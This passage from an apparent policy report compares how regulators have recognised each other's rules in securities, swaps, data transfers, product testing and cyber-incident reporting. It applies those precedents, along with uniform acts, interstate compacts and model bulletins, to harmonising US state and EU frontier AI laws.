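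The SEC kept its power to punish false statements. If a Canadian mining company conceals a collapsed shaft, the SEC and American investors can sue under US law, even if a Canadian regulator cleared the prospectus. In most cases the company must also have at least $75 million of publicly held shares and have reported in Canada for a year. These requirements stop a new shell company from using Canada to avoid SEC review.

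New York could treat California's documents the same way. It could accept the framework a developer published under SB 53, add a cover page for anything only New York requires, and still sue if the developer broke its promises. However, the SEC relies on a Canadian official having read the prospectus. SB 53 doesn't require anyone in California to review a framework, so New York couldn't rely on another regulator's judgment. Accepting the EU's version would be even harder, because the Code lets developers keep most of it confidential.

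Canada has no national securities regulator, so its provinces wrote matching rules, and the SEC worked with them without a treaty. The constitutional ban on states making treaties therefore might not stop California from accepting foreign documents through its own statute.

The SEC originally considered including the UK in the system, but no country has joined besides the US and Canada. Few American companies use it to raise money in Canada. It also didn't protect Canadian companies from later changes in US law. When Congress tightened corporate reporting rules in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, executives of Canadian companies that used the system also had to certify their reports personally.

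### Swap dealers and clearing houses

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required foreign banks that deal heavily in swaps with Americans to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. A registered French bank then faced two sets of rules on risk management and record-keeping. In December 2013 the CFTC decided that dealers from six jurisdictions, including the EU, could meet many of its requirements by following their home rules. It compared the rules by what they achieved, not by their wording, and kept the power to inspect dealers and sue them.

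The CFTC was stricter about information, accepting trade reports sent to a foreign database only if it had direct access to the data. New York similarly requires copies of federal incident reports on frontier AI, but California does not.

Financial trade groups sued over the CFTC's cross-border policy, but a court upheld most of it in 2014. Some American banks stopped guaranteeing their foreign affiliates' swaps, which took those trades outside many CFTC rules. Substituted compliance couldn't prevent this kind of arbitrage, because a bank that could avoid a CFTC rule entirely didn't need permission to follow a foreign rule instead.

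The dispute over clearing houses was harder to settle. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one of them fails. It collects deposits, called margin, to cover that risk. For exchange-traded contracts, EU rules based margin on taking two days to sell a failed member's positions, while US rules based it on one. If losses grow with the square root of time, a common assumption in risk models, a clearing house that needs $100 million for one day needs about $141 million for two. But the way American clearing houses calculated clients' margin could require larger deposits, so neither system was clearly safer.

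The two sides announced a settlement in February 2016, in CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016). The EU would accept the American rules if US clearing houses met three conditions:

- They had to collect two days' margin on members' own positions in exchange-traded contracts.
- They had to limit how sharply margin demands could rise in a crisis.
- They had to hold enough resources to survive the failure of their two largest members.

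The conditions exempted American farm contracts traded and cleared within the US. In return, CFTC staff would propose letting EU clearing houses meet most requirements by following EU rules.

A deadline probably helped the EU and US agree on how to regulate clearing houses. EU companies had to start clearing certain interest-rate contracts on 21 June 2016, and many wanted to use American clearing houses. A&O Shearman's *EU-US Agreement on Regulation of Central Counterparties* says the impasse had "threatened to paralyse the financial markets". Frontier AI has no similar deadline, because a developer can already sell in both markets by following both sets of rules.

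The European Commission was too optimistic when it said its equivalence decision for US clearing houses allowed compliance with "only one set of rules" (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *European Commission adopts equivalence decision for central counterparties (‘CCPs’) in USA*). The law firm Gibson Dunn (2016) pointed out that an EU clearing house with American customers still had to register with the CFTC or arrange an exemption. The announcement also described only a majority of EU requirements as comparable, without listing the others. The deal did not cover SEC-regulated clearing houses, which waited until 2021 for an EU decision.

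Within two years of the deal, the EU proposed tighter supervision of foreign clearing houses, and the CFTC's chairman objected that this would break the agreement. *The Role of the European Union Equivalence Regime in Global Capital Markets* (Wang, 2026) describes EU equivalence as "conditional reliance" on foreign regulators. The conditions can be political. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during negotiations over a much broader treaty, although Swiss trading rules had not weakened.

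### Personal data and the European courts

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection. The Commission can lift the restriction by finding a country's protection adequate, and it has made three such decisions for American companies that join a certification scheme. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

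The court objected mainly that US intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge this, even if the companies had not necessarily broken any promises. It required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which could use different methods as long as the result was no weaker.

More than 5,000 companies were relying on Privacy Shield when the court struck it down without a grace period. A company that kept European customers' records in Virginia immediately needed another legal basis, and the alternatives were risky. Ireland's regulator later fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers made under one of them.

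The Commission adopted a replacement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The framework still depends heavily on a presidential executive order. It also relies on reviews by a US privacy oversight board, which lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its Democratic members.

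Any European acceptance of American AI rules could have the same weakness. A president could abandon the White House Accord or revoke an executive order overnight, so a federal statute would be a much safer basis.

### Product tests and drug inspections

The 1998 EU–US mutual recognition agreement covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices. For equipment, each side accepted the other's testers but kept its own rules. A laboratory in Ohio could certify that a modem met European requirements, so the manufacturer did not have to repeat the test in Europe.

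This worked reasonably well for telecommunications and interference. It failed for electrical safety, because the US workplace safety agency insisted on assessing European laboratories itself, and the EU eventually suspended that part of the agreement. The part on medical devices never fully worked either.

The US and the European Union took two decades to put mutual recognition of medicine factory inspections fully into practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not ready to trust every European country's inspectors. Congress gave it clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections in 2012, the two sides rewrote the medicines section of their mutual recognition agreement in 2017, and the FDA finished recognizing the EU's national inspectorates in July 2019. Each side can now usually skip inspecting a factory that the other has inspected.

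The same two governments signed all these parts on the same day, which makes it useful to compare the sectors. A laboratory can compare a modem's radio interference with a fixed limit, while a drug inspector has to judge whether a factory is well run. Testing whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen is more like the inspector's job, which suggests that regulators would need years of checking each other's evaluators to recognize such tests.

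### One cyber report for several agencies

In 2023 a federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed federal requirements to report cyber incidents, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. The Department of Homeland Security led the review under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create another reporting requirement but includes an exception meant to reduce duplication.

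Companies would have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. They could skip this report if they gave substantially similar information, in a similar time, to another federal agency that had agreed to share it with CISA. A hospital's report to the health department probably wouldn't count if the hospital took the full 60 days that health privacy rules allow for reporting a large data breach.

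CIRCIA could also cover AI developers directly. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the rule would generally apply to companies above a size limit in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would require them to report a substantial loss of confidentiality. If a developer's weights were stolen on a Monday, as in the earlier example, it would probably have to tell CISA by Thursday noon even if nobody was injured. That would partly fill the gap in the state laws, but California and New York might never see the report.

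More than four and a half years after Congress passed the statute, none of this is in force and no company has been able to use the exception. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024, estimated that it would cover about 316,000 entities, and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025. A funding lapse then delayed public meetings planned for the spring, which CISA held in June, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). The agency missed another target in September and sent the final rule to the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still there on 10 November.

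Companies also doubt that the rule will do much to reduce duplication. Commenters complained that the 2024 proposal took no substantial steps to align with other reporting rules, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into alignment in the forthcoming final version, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

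If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department and CISA could sign a sharing agreement so that one report about stolen weights satisfied both. Their reporting deadlines would match, and a common form could cover what each agency needs.

### Conditions that recur

The regulators in these cases usually wanted comparable results and rarely demanded identical rules. They also wanted access to information, a way to withdraw, and some reason to trust the other regulator's enforcement. Frontier AI rules can be assessed against the same conditions.

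California's designation test requires a federal reporting standard to be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A 72-hour federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15-day deadline. But if the federal agency took a month to tell California about an incident, state officials would learn of it later than they do now. California should therefore compare when state officials would learn of an incident, as well as when the developer must report it.

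Comparing results is harder between the US and the EU because nobody can yet measure how much a safety framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Clearing-house regulators could calculate how much money each margin rule would produce. The EU could still accept parts of an American regime, as it did in 2016. For example, it could accept American evidence on cybersecurity and weapons risks and ask for additional evidence on harmful manipulation.

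California's law also doesn't guarantee that the state would receive information reported to another regulator. California could fix this by adding one sentence requiring copies, like the one in New York's law, or by signing a sharing agreement before it designates another regulator's rules. The European Commission can already share confidential information with foreign regulators, but no US federal office receives mandatory incident reports about frontier AI.

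If California revoked its designation, the disruption would be small because developers would go back to filing a short form. Suddenly ending recognition between the US and the EU could do more damage, especially if a developer had relied on American tests and needed new ones before it could release a model in Europe. Six months' notice, except in emergencies, would reduce the damage.

Trust is the hardest condition to meet. SB 53 reduces the need for it by letting the state's Attorney General sue a developer that misses a designated federal deadline. The SEC kept similar powers over Canadian companies. However, the Attorney General must first learn that a report is late, so this protection also depends on information-sharing.

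The EU has less reason to trust American enforcement, since the US has no federal frontier statute and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The Commission has already complained that it learned of some AI incidents from the press. The Commission would probably want to see an American regulator investigate a few serious cases competently before relying on that regulator.

Meeting all four conditions would not guarantee an agreement. The clearing-house talks took years even though both regimes followed the same international principles, and political disputes can end recognition even when the rules work well. Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because negotiations that fail quietly leave fewer records. These histories are useful for designing a clause, but not for calculating the chance that a deal on AI would last.

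### Proposals for AI

Several recent proposals would apply these methods to AI. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) suggests mutual recognition agreements under which the US or Asian countries would accept AI models approved under the EU's AI Act. This doesn't fit frontier models, because neither the EU nor the US states issue approvals for them before release. Under *Recital 127* in the AI Act's preamble, the European Commission should also pursue mutual recognition agreements, but these would cover test results from foreign bodies that meet European requirements.

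Recognizing another regulator's audits is more plausible. Fintech News Singapore describes a proposal for financial regulators to accept one another's AI audits and risk assessments. Frontier AI audits from Illinois will be available from 2028, but a foreign regulator won't be able to tell from them whether a model is dangerous.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) makes a less ambitious proposal, in which regulators would agree only on what an evaluation report must contain, such as the exact model version, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the test met its own standard without having to repeat the test. Each country would keep its own safety threshold, and testers could keep using different methods.

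A common report would still not show whether the testers were competent, and Christoph acknowledges that qualified evaluators are scarce. He suggests minimum operating conditions and a light accreditation process. *Position* (2026) goes further, suggesting that regulators could require high-risk systems to follow ISO-like technical standards. It warns that badly designed requirements can lead companies to act strategically instead of making their products safer. For example, a developer might train a model to do well on the certified test without fixing the underlying danger.

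Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) sets out several degrees of cooperation on incidents between the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. They could run a joint incident registry, align their definitions, or only share the reports they receive. Under the proposal, each would separately monitor highly sensitive incidents, including cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This could exclude the theft of model weights from the cooperation, although it is one of the incidents a second government most needs to hear about.

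*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of relying on a regulator that later fails. It argues that the UK should accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. The same approach would suit California, which could accept federal reports in ordinary cases but keep the right to demand information from a developer if the federal agency did nothing.

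Some writers doubt that older precedents will transfer. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, argues that financial supervisors could agree on stability as a goal after 2008, but that governments disagree about the purpose of digital rules. This is a strong objection to recognizing another regulator's rules on manipulation or fundamental rights, but a weaker one for rules on biological weapons and the theft of model weights, which almost every government wants to prevent. Paech recommends binding cooperation where interests align and accepting differences elsewhere.

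Legal differences are another obstacle. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governments regulate similar subjects but diverge in almost everything else. Of the jurisdictions it covers, only the EU has binding general AI law in all four areas studied. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examines fields including trade, aviation and shipping, and concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

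The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that the state laws and the June federal draft are moving toward a system that the EU would recognize. But it compares them mainly with the EU's rules for high-risk systems and acknowledges that general-purpose models don't fit that pattern well.

A shared incident form would be a sensible place for regulators to start. They would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and each could keep its own deadline and power to sue. If they handled the reports well for a few years, they would have some evidence about whether to trust one another with audits and model evaluations.

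## Uniform acts, interstate compacts and model bills

A shared incident form would still leave each state with its own law and regulator. States can go further without Congress by enacting the same text or setting up a joint regulator. The formal ways of doing this are slow. A uniform act usually takes years to draft before it reaches any legislature, whereas New York and Illinois reused most of the text of California's frontier AI law within about nine months.

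### How states adopt a uniform act

The Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, drafts laws for states to enact in the same words. Its more than 300 members are lawyers, judges and law professors whom the states appoint. A project goes through four steps:

1. A study committee considers whether the subject needs a common law and whether states would be likely to enact one.
2. A drafting committee writes the text. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees*, it typically meets three times a year for at least two years, and its meetings are open to the public.
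3. The whole commission debates the draft at its annual meeting. The members vote by state, and approval takes at least twenty states, as the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) explains.
4. Commissioners ask their own legislatures to enact the act. No legislature has to, and many make changes.

At the last step, a state legislature may delay a uniform act or require changes to it. A uniform act on consumer debt judgments has been in committee in Pennsylvania since March 2025. In *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026), Stradley Ronon expects that it will pass only with changes that satisfy a Philadelphia legal aid group.

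In 1999 the commission approved two acts on electronic commerce, with opposite results. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) gives electronic signatures and records the same legal effect as paper ones. It took about three years from the commission's decision to start drafting in August 1996 (Gabriel, 2000). California enacted it first, and by 2001 the American Corporate Counsel Association (2001) counted 23 states that had enacted "all or portions" of it. Illinois became the 49th state to adopt it in June 2021 (DLA Piper, *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption*, 2021). That left only New York, whose governor had signed a separate e-signature law in September 1999 (Thelen Reid, *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law*).

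The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set contract rules for software and other digital information. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, both in 2000. WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground* describes a dispute between the technology industry and groups representing consumers and software users. Three states passed laws to stop the act from applying to their residents. The commission withdrew its support in July 2003, citing "widespread political opposition", according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Develoments of Note* (2003).

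The same commission wrote UETA and UCITA at about the same time, so its drafting procedure can't explain why most states adopted UETA but not UCITA. UETA helped nearly everyone who wanted to do business online, whereas many software buyers thought UCITA favored the sellers. A uniform act on frontier AI disclosure would probably have more in common with UETA, since three legislatures have already accepted nearly identical text. Most states could easily reject an act that banned dangerous releases, as they did UCITA.

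Legislatures may not enact a uniform act even when the commission strongly supports it. Troutman Pepper's *A Step Toward a Uniform State Privacy Law* (2021) reports that the commission approved a Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in 2021 by 52 votes to 1, after two years of work. More than a year later no legislature had enacted it, according to Georgetown Law Technology Review's *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act*. The act would have accepted compliance with similar privacy laws, such as California's or the EU's, and the Review argued that this left states with no reason to adopt it. Many states had already begun to copy Virginia's or California's law instead, according to JD Supra. A uniform frontier act would compete with California's SB 53 in the same way, so its drafters would be wise to start from SB 53's wording.

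The Uniform Law Commission has no frontier AI project as of December 2026. Its *Study Committees* lists one committee devoted to AI, which covers only state governments' own use of it. That committee dates from September 2023, according to CDIA, a trade association, and has not yet led to a drafting committee. A drafting project on pornographic deepfakes is inactive, and none of the four acts the commission approved in July 2026 was about AI. If a frontier AI committee began work in January 2027 and spent one year on study and two on drafting, the commission could first vote on its act in July 2030.

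### A federal law that yields to the uniform text

In June 2000, when fewer than half of the states had enacted UETA, Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). It made electronic signatures valid nationwide but allowed states to replace the main federal rules with their own. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives a state two ways to do this:

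- It can enact UETA as the commission approved it in 1999.
- It can write its own procedures, if they are consistent with E-SIGN and don't favor a particular technology. A state law adopted after 30 June 2000 must also refer to E-SIGN by name.

West Virginia adopted UETA and expressly invoked the exception in the *Relationship with federal law* section of its code. New York didn't adopt UETA, but a company there can still rely on an electronic signature because E-SIGN applies. A holdout state therefore causes much less trouble than it would if the uniform act were the only law.

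Congress could use this design for frontier AI by enacting the FRONTIER Act's duties as the national rule and letting a named uniform act replace them in any state that enacts it. If an intruder stole a developer's weights, the developer would report to a state agency in states with the uniform act and to the Commerce Department everywhere else, under matching definitions. The federal duties would work as a floor only if the uniform act were at least as strict. Congress would make that comparison once, when it named the act, so courts would not have to decide state by state which rule was "more protective".

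One of the design's two weaknesses concerns states that change the uniform text. Slides by the law firm Goodwin Procter give four possible readings of E-SIGN for such states, the strictest being "Official Text or nothing". If Illinois enacted a uniform frontier act and added its annual audit, it could lose the whole exception under that reading, even for the parts it had copied exactly. Congress could prevent this by stating which additions a state may make.

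The other weakness is that E-SIGN refers to the 1999 text of UETA. A state that enacted a revised UETA would have to rely on the second route for the changes. That has mattered little for signatures, but a frontier law tied to a compute threshold from 2027 would soon be out of date. Congress could accept every later version automatically, but that would let a body outside the federal government decide when federal law gives way to state law. A safer clause would require the Commerce Department to approve each revision.

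### Interstate compacts

An interstate compact is a contract between states. Each legislature enacts the same text, and the compact takes effect once the required number have joined. After that, a member can't change the terms on its own the way it could amend an ordinary statute, though most compacts let members withdraw.

The Constitution requires Congress's consent for "any Agreement or Compact" between states, but the Supreme Court reads this requirement narrowly. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it said that states need consent only for agreements that would increase their political power in a way that could interfere with federal supremacy. In 1978 the Court upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved. The compact created a joint commission, but each state could reject the commission's rules and leave at any time.

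A frontier AI compact under which states only shared staff and a filing system would probably not need congressional consent under these cases. A compact whose commission could block a model's release nationwide would be much riskier without consent. Consent would also turn the compact into federal law and protect it from most claims that the states are interfering with interstate commerce, but states that asked for it would again have to wait for Congress.

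The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, in force since 2006, has a commission that serves as a shared regulator. An insurer can file a new life insurance policy once with the commission and, if it is approved, sell it in the member states. More than 40 states have joined, but California and New York stayed out for at least the first fifteen years. The commission can adopt a new product standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard then applies in every member state that doesn't opt out. State officials still supervise how insurers treat their customers.

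The Colorado Supreme Court limited the commission's power in *Amica Life Insurance Co. v. Wertz* (2020). A commission standard let insurers exclude deaths by suicide for two years after a policy began, while a Colorado statute allowed only one year. The court held that Colorado's legislature could not give an interstate commission the power to override a state statute, at least without Congress's consent to the compact. The same problem could arise if a frontier AI commission lowered the compute threshold to 5×10^25 while a member state's statute still set it at 10^26.

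No interstate compact on frontier AI appears to exist, and no compact body appears to have adopted rules for frontier developers. A compact could start with California, New York and Illinois sharing a portal, secure storage and a few specialists, while each state's Attorney General kept the power to sue. That would deal with the duplicated filings and some of the agency costs without requiring 40 members.

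### Model bills and informal copying

Insurance regulators have produced the most widely adopted common text on AI. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) approved a model bulletin on how insurers should govern their use of AI, including a written program for managing its risks. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (NAIC, 2026). Twenty-one of these 25 did so in 2024, and only Hawaii has since March 2025. Illinois has adopted the bulletin, while California and New York are among four states with their own guidance or rules.

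NAIC doesn't check how closely states followed its AI model bulletin, but Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) finds "little to no material changes" in the states' versions. The bulletin spread quickly because it only explains how existing law applies, so commissioners could issue it without a legislative vote. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* stresses that the bulletin isn't a model law. Regulators split into two camps when they discussed writing a model law in 2025, according to Hilton's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (2025).

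States could not have created the frontier AI duties by bulletin, because no existing law required them. But the agencies that enforce those duties could issue a joint bulletin on undefined terms their statutes share, such as "loss of control". Courts wouldn't have to follow it, but developers would get the same interpretation from all three states.

Legislators have also tried to coordinate. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reports that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, described plans for a multistate AI group in May 2023. By October 2024 the group had over 200 members from more than 45 states, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) convened it. The group planned to release draft model bills for the 2025 sessions, though IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* notes that members didn't have to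 endorse them.

The results were poor. Virginia's legislature passed a high-risk AI bill based on Colorado's law and the group's model bill, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025, according to National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum had stopped coordinating the group that February, and in April Maroney said the group was "on pause". Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) also mentions an investigation that Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had disclosed earlier that month. His disclosure came after the Forum withdrew, so it can't have caused the withdrawal, though pressure may have begun earlier.

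Members planned to meet again in July 2025, the day after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). AI CERTs, a certification company, says that a Princeton research center took over as convener. The group had worked mostly on discrimination and consumer transparency, so it might not produce a frontier bill even if it fully recovered.

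States have a longer record of informally copying one another's privacy laws. More than 20 states have passed a version of a bill first introduced in Washington State in 2019, although Washington itself has not, according to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*. EPIC and PIRG's *State of Privacy 2025* (2025) describes the common approach as the technology industry's favored bill. State privacy regulators credit "intentional collaboration among the states" in the California Attorney General's *Privacy Authorities Letter Re AI Moratorium*. Both could be right, since legislators can collaborate on a text that companies also like. The laws have since diverged in which companies they cover, what counts as sensitive data and how much data a company may collect, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025).

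Utah could be the next state to copy the frontier text. Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, which the White House called "unfixable", in the session that opens in January 2027. If it passes, a developer could reuse much of the framework it wrote for California but would need a new document for the child protection plan the bill requires. The bill would also be the first frontier law from a Republican-led state, which would make it harder to dismiss these laws as a Democratic project.

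### Which tool could handle yearly revisions

| Tool | Speed | Does the text stay the same? | How states update a threshold | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | UETA: three years to draft, about two more to reach 23 states | Mostly, but legislatures make changes | Each legislature amends its law | Each state |
| Compact with a commission | Usually several years | Yes, apart from opt-outs | The commission votes | Shared approvals; states supervise conduct |
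| Model bulletin | 21 jurisdictions in 13 months | Nearly | Each regulator issues a new bulletin, within existing law | Each state's regulator |
| Copied bill | Three frontier laws in about nine months | The core does; additions differ | Each legislature amends its law, unless it has given an agency the power | Each state |

Uniform acts do worst on updating. The Uniform Law Commission's trade secrets act is law in 52 jurisdictions but has gone 40 years without an update, according to the commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025). Suppose the compute needed to build a dangerous model halved every year as training methods improved. If drafting took three years, a threshold of 10^26 operations chosen at the start would be eight times too high before any legislature voted on the act. It would need to be 1.25×10^25 to cover a model with the same abilities.

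States could avoid this by putting the duties in a statute and the threshold in a regulation. Each year, officials from the participating states would agree on a threshold, and each state's agency would adopt it under its own law. No outside commission would be overriding a statute, which largely removes the problem in the Colorado case. California's legislature would first have to delegate the power to set the threshold, since the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. New York and Illinois might have to do the same.

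One agency could still refuse the agreed number or adopt it late, leaving developers with two thresholds for a while. That risk seems tolerable with three states, but with twenty, the yearly rulemakings would rarely finish together. At that point, a compact commission that could change the number for all its members in one vote would be worth the years it takes to set up.
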